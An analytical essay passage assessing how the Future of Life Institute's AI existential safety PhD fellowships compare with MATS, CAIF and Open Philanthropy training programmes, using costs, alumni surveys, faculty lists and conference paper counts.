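Two other grants helped start laboratories, and may have done more for the field than spending the same money on individual students would have. CAIF gave $500,000 to Vincent Conitzer for a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, and two of CAIF's first 16 PhD fellows were students there. A grant of £166,370 to Oxford allowed Jakob Foerster's new group to hire a postdoc, Christian Schroeder de Witt. By 2025 Schroeder de Witt was co-supervising two of CAIF's PhD fellows, and Foerster supervised two more in the 2026 class.

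A laboratory can keep taking students after the first grant runs out, whereas a fellowship ends with the fellow's doctorate. CAIF may simply favour applicants from laboratories it already knows, but the supervisors are available either way. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025) wrote that many CAIF-funded projects were unfinished and that it was too early to judge their long-term effects.

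### What MATS's alumni report

MATS trains researchers differently. Fellows move to Berkeley or London, or occasionally work remotely, and do a research project with a mentor. Many mentors work at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to MATS, a research manager also checks on fellows' progress, and in past cohorts fellows wrote a research plan and then presented a poster. MATS says it looks for people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook", including technical researchers with no experience of machine learning, whom few doctoral programmes in the subject would admit.

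The most detailed evidence on MATS's results is a survey of its first four cohorts, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. MATS got 72 replies in 2024, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. While 68% had published alignment research, the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, which 45% had written. Forum posts can contain good research, but they usually count for little in university hiring.

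More than half of the alumni did not reply, and people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 56 reported working on alignment. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the nonrespondents worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. It is presumably well inside that range, but the survey results aren't enough to determine where.

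A correction to the survey shows how much its results depend on who replies. The published results listed one respondent (1.4%) as working on AI capabilities. MATS later disclosed that three alumni from these cohorts had chosen that answer, but two had replied too late to be included. Two of the three were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

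MATS also asked alumni what difference it had made, and 78% of respondents said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This is weak evidence, because people can't observe the career they would otherwise have had, and those who enjoyed a programme may overestimate its effect. An alumnus could also answer "possibly" while thinking that the paper would most likely have appeared anyway.

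Some of the answers are more persuasive because they are specific. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, is well placed to judge how it began, and he has said that the company "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". However, one respondent said that leaving for MATS had slightly affected their relationship with their PhD supervisor, and another found the experience slightly negative overall and became less involved in AI safety afterwards.

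The survey is more useful for learning which parts of the programme people valued. About 82% said their peers provided much of its value, slightly more than said the same of their mentors, and 63% met a research collaborator. Doctoral fellows are spread across universities, so they have less contact with peers, although both FLI and Open Philanthropy organised events for them.

The newest totals are larger but less informative. In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS counted 446 fellows and more than 150 papers, and reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded an organisation or company in the field. MATS gives no response rate or method for these figures, so they may have the same bias as the survey. About 75% of fellows stay on for another six to twelve months, so many get much more than twelve weeks of training.

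Adding up the successes of all four programmes would count some people more than once. Treutlein, Jenner and Oesterheld all have links to MATS as well as a Buterin fellowship. At least six of CAIF's 30 PhD fellows had been through MATS or were there when CAIF chose them. For people who do both, MATS is part of a university career rather than an alternative to one. CAIF also paid for the MATS place of one of the six, Zora Che, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*.

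### What a place costs

A Buterin fellow can receive up to $250,000 in stipend and research funds over five years, not counting tuition. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes the stipend as the university's usual rate, up to $40,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's awards averaged less, at $218,000 including tuition, partly because some of its fellows were well into their doctorates when they won. Gleave, for instance, was in his fifth year.

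A MATS place is much cheaper than an FLI fellowship, but its cost has gone up. In a fundraising discussion about the 2026 programmes, Kidd, speaking for MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. This marginal cost probably leaves out much of the spending on staff and offices that MATS would need anyway. MATS has since improved its terms, and offers fellows starting in January 2027 $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. Over twelve weeks, that comes to about $62,000 for a fellow who uses the whole computing budget, before housing, meals, travel and staff.

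FLI could pay for about four technical MATS places with the money for one doctoral fellow, or fewer once all costs are included. But the doctorate is cheaper per month, since a technical MATS fellow can cost more in twelve weeks than a Buterin fellow's stipend and research fund cost in a year.

Neither comparison measures value, because the programmes produce different things. MATS, for example, can't award the doctorate that a future professor normally needs. Results also vary widely between participants, which averages don't show. If Hobbhahn is right about Apollo Research, that one company might justify the cost of many places that produced nothing useful, and a professor who trains 20 students might do the same for a doctoral programme.

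The comparison also depends on what people would have done without the money. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, so the stipends may have changed little for them. A fellowship may likewise change little for a doctoral student whose adviser would have paid for the same research. Spending $250,000 on a student who would otherwise have worked on something else could be better value than a cheap place for somebody who needed no help.

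### Less money for whole doctorates

None of the three funders of doctorates currently offers a new student the full cost of a PhD. Open Philanthropy stopped after 2022, CAIF has dropped living stipends for 2027, and FLI took no applications this autumn. FLI and CAIF still have fellows, and FLI may yet reopen its programme.

Meanwhile, MATS added an autumn cohort in 2026, and Kidd described plans to expand the summer and winter cohorts from 100 fellows to 120. He also called MATS "well-funded by Coefficient Giving", the new name of Open Philanthropy, so a funder that once paid for doctorates is helping to pay for the expansion of short courses.

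One argument for this is that a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not finish until 2032, and a funder who expects very powerful AI before then will want researchers sooner. None of the three has publicly given this reason, though, and they may just have found the fellowships expensive or hard to run. The change hurts universities, because short courses can send them better-prepared applicants but don't pay for those applicants' doctorates. Many applicants will again depend on an adviser with a grant for a particular project.

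## Did FLI help to make AI existential safety an academic specialty?

AI safety, broadly defined, is now close to being an academic specialty. AI existential safety, the narrower subject that FLI wanted to build, is less established. FLI probably helped, mainly by making the subject easier to enter and more respectable, but most of the growth seems to have had other causes.

### Papers and conferences

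A specialty needs publication venues, faculty posts, doctoral places and regular funding, and the evidence is strongest for venues. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted since 2019. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify whether it was about AI safety. It found 31 safety papers in 2021, or 0.7% of that year's accepted papers, and 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, though the 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS.

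Much of this work may not be existential safety. The analysis does not score papers for their relevance to existential risk, because language models turned out to judge this badly. The largest category is interpretability, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, and FLI would count only some of them as existential safety. Topics closer to FLI's concerns are rare. Scheming and deception had 34 papers, agent foundations had 27, and control, which means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to, had nine. Together they make up 3% of the safety papers. The share that meets FLI's definition must be higher, since some interpretability research has the same purpose, but these categories don't show how much higher.

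The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs another large conference, which has a special track for alignment with some review criteria of its own. AAAI wants researchers to treat alignment as a set of fundamental questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". AAAI (2025) published 66 papers in the track, and AAAI (2026) published 106. Some of the 2026 papers fit FLI's purpose well, such as one Casper co-wrote on attacking the safeguards around AI models. But others were about diagnosing melanoma and testing how well language models write Chinese essays.

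Broader counts are even less useful for measuring existential safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, found about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts this at about 2% of all AI research, using what ETO calls "a very broad definition". ETO's *AI safety* lists Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, among the ten companies with the most articles. *How we define AI safety* explains that ETO had to write its own definition because the subject had no authoritative journal and no accepted standard for what belongs in it.

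### Posts, doctoral places and grants

Universities now advertise jobs in AI safety, though not always in FLI's sense of the term. The University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2026) is a permanent post in a group that studies the safety of complex engineered systems and has long worked with Rolls-Royce and Jaguar Land Rover. FLI would probably exclude much of that work, for the same reason it excludes work on preventing car crashes. The University of Oxford's *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026) is closer to FLI's subject, but the contract lasts one year, with a possible second.

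Other departments hire more broadly. The University of California, Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML* lists safety, interpretability and controllability among many acceptable specialisms. That job could go to someone who works on existential safety or to someone who works on more efficient hardware. These are only three advertisements, so they illustrate what universities want but don't show how many such jobs exist.

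The British government pays for more doctoral places than FLI, which has supported 17 doctoral fellows. According to the University of York's *Applicant FAQs*, its SAINTS centre took its first students in September 2024 and plans to train 60 over five years. But York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* page describes research on the "lifelong safety assurance" of autonomous systems, which again is a much wider subject than existential safety.

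The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, another government-funded centre, is older than the Buterin fellowships. News items on its *Training the next generation of experts* page suggest that its fifth cohort arrived around 2023, so it probably took its first students in about 2019. One of its students, Matt MacDermott, was a member of FLI's community by April 2024, so at least one of the people FLI recognises as existential safety researchers trained on public money.

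The best evidence of government funding for FLI's own subject is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs with partners. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60. The money went to mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists. AISI's *The Alignment Project* offered up to £1 million, which would pay for several doctorates. But AISI closed applications and thought it would probably not run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to make other academic grants. Professors can't plan research groups around funding that may not be offered again, and FLI's programme is also paused, so regular funding looks much weaker than the number of papers would suggest.

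### What the faculty list measures

FLI's list is the closest thing to a count of professors who work specifically on existential safety. It had 34 faculty members in April 2024 and 64 in November 2026. Nobody left, and the 30 who joined include well-known machine learning researchers such as Elad Hazan at Princeton and Philip Torr at Oxford.

Some of this growth is weak evidence of growth in the field, since the Future of Life Institute attracts professors with the prospect of funded students. Fazl Barez, a senior researcher at Oxford, was already in the community in 2024 and has since moved from the list of researchers to the list of faculty. Jin is on the faculty list because of her fellowship. The list also includes a lecturer at an observatory and a visiting professor of law.

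Some entries are incomplete or out of date. FLI lists Samuel Bowman only at New York University, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) names him as the leader of a safety team at Anthropic. FLI lists Anca Dragan only at Berkeley, but the review puts a paper she led under Google DeepMind. Both may still hold their university posts, but a student hoping to work with them would want to know about their industry jobs.

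FLI's faculty list also omits Casper, now an assistant professor at Harvard, and Raghunathan and Henderson, two of the professors who came through Open Philanthropy's fellowship. *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, a rival list linked to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, includes Martin Wattenberg at Harvard and David Bau at Northeastern, neither of whom is on FLI's. The 64 names are therefore a better measure of how many academics accept the label "existential safety" than of how many do the research.

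### How FLI could have mattered

The Future of Life Institute credits its fellows with "helping to strengthen the global talent pipeline". FLI could have contributed to this most directly by giving them money that didn't depend on an adviser's grant. If that money had supported a large share of the field's research, many papers would acknowledge it. In the analysis of machine learning conferences, eight safety papers credited FLI and 120 credited Open Philanthropy. For both funders, the search missed some acknowledgements and left out workshop papers and preprints. Open Philanthropy's total also includes papers supported by grants unrelated to its fellowship, so the comparison is between the funders rather than their fellowships.

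FLI also made it easier for students to find a supervisor. People use the list, and critics of academic safety research have gone through it to judge who could supervise new ideas. But a determined student had other ways to find a professor, and it's hard to say how many would have given up without FLI's help.

In support of a public label, *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute AI existential* says that the community "gives a reputation to the field" and signals that academics consider the problem important and tractable. This is plausible, since a doctoral student can point to Stuart Russell's name when a sceptical department asks whether this is a real subject. But Russell was eminent long before he joined the list, so he lent his reputation to it. FLI's contribution was to collect such names in one place.

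FLI's campaigning could have made it harder to establish AI existential safety as an academic specialty. The page that lists the professors also links to FLI's position that companies are developing frontier AI in "an unsafe and unaccountable manner". Some academics who worry about AI may not want their names next to a political position. All 34 professors listed in April 2024 were still listed in November 2026, which is mildly reassuring, but we can't tell from the list who decided not to apply.

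Using an outside academic panel to choose the first fellows could also have helped. It probably made the award more credible to universities than if FLI's own staff had chosen them. The panel's 25 members also had to read proposals on existential safety, and some may have become more interested in it. There is little evidence that either effect was large. AISI has since used expert reviewers and a moderation board for a much bigger programme, so FLI's approach is no longer unusual.

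### Timing and scale

If the fellowships had driven the growth in research, the growth should have followed them. The table compares the number of safety papers at the three machine learning conferences with the number of new Buterin fellows.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers | New Buterin fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | – |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | – |
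| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 9 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 4 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 2 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 3 |

The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the research it prompted would have reached conferences in large numbers at about the time of the jump. ChatGPT is a much better explanation than FLI's fellowships, because the first fellows were still early in their doctorates and the later classes were small. Part of the jump may also be an artefact, because the category centres on frontier AI and misalignment, and the model may have missed older papers that described similar problems in other terms.

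Most of the new papers came from people with no visible connection to the organisations and charities that specialise in AI safety. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a verified link to one of them, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with available text in 2026. Company researchers also contributed, with Google DeepMind staff appearing on 107 safety papers over the whole period, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51.

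FLI's fellows are few even compared with the number of specialists. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. FLI named 18 fellows in those years. Even if none of them would have entered the field without FLI, they would account for only 6% of the increase, and several were already in the field. The estimate starts from a list of known organisations, so it may leave out many academics. If it does, the fellows' share is even smaller.

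A defender of FLI could argue that early support matters more than these numbers suggest, because it might have prepared universities to respond when ChatGPT was released. A few professors can train many students, and a government that wants to fund alignment research needs academics who can review the proposals. But Open Philanthropy had been funding doctorates since 2018, and the British centre for safe and trusted AI had probably opened by 2019. If FLI did have a large early influence, it more likely came from its 2015 research grants than from the fellowships, because the grants came before both of these programmes.

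### Does the money reward relabelled work?

Some critics think FLI's rules favour the wrong research. They argued this in the comments on *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, a 2024 report by Ryan Kidd and three colleagues at MATS. One commenter, Tsvi, wanted funders to support bright young people for about three years, without a plan and with little evaluation. He thought existing research was not on course to solve the core problems of aligning very powerful AI, so the field needed people who would try something new.

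Tsvi accepted that FLI's requirement of an adviser's support was reasonable, even necessary, but he thought it gave professors an incentive to be dishonest about their interest to get a funded student. Of the dozen or so professors on FLI's list whom he knew anything about, he guessed that one or two would happily supervise truly exploratory work. He also objected to requiring applicants to write a technical specification, because a new approach is not "something someone can already write a technical specification of".

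Another comment, a little more generous, said that three or four professors were worth recommending, though it didn't name them, provided that they agreed to the exploratory aims in advance. It said that most of the others had written nothing to suggest they knew what the core problems were. A further comment discussed a list of 213 research problems, almost certainly from the agenda that Anwar wrote with 41 others. It suggested that perhaps five or ten of them could lead to real progress on the core problems, though many more might help with short-term safety.

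Kidd replied that even with much more money to give away, he wasn't sure unconditional stipends were best, because young researchers also need mentors, useful feedback, practical support and sometimes access to the most advanced models. He thought guaranteed funding such as the Buterin fellowship already reduced the risk of steering people away from exploratory work. He also recommended a guide to doctorates, which argued that advisers have good reason to help their students because universities judge them by their students' success. Tsvi saw this incentive as part of the problem, since an adviser who wants publications will push the student towards work that is easy to publish.

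Tsvi is probably right about the incentive, but he admitted that his figure was a guess. The fellows themselves are less likely to have relabelled their work, because many already worked in AI safety before they applied. FLI also funded Stiennon's work on agent foundations, which is well outside mainstream machine learning.

Universities may also be more open to new ideas than the alternatives. In 31 interviews by Kidd and his colleagues, people from universities valued researchers who develop new approaches more than people from AI companies or small safety organisations did. Funders of independent researchers mostly wanted proposals within a few existing directions. A young person with an unusual idea might therefore do better with a tolerant professor than with a grant to work alone.

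The case for peer review is that people who doubt AI could cause extinction still need a way to tell good research on the subject from bad. A reviewer can reject the premise and still check whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Hiring committees also rely on publications, so a field that ignored conferences and journals would produce few professors. Tsvi would reply that no academic structure exists for judging work on the core problems, and he wanted funders to tell students so. If he is right, his point is mainly an argument against trying to make existential safety an academic specialty, however much FLI helped.
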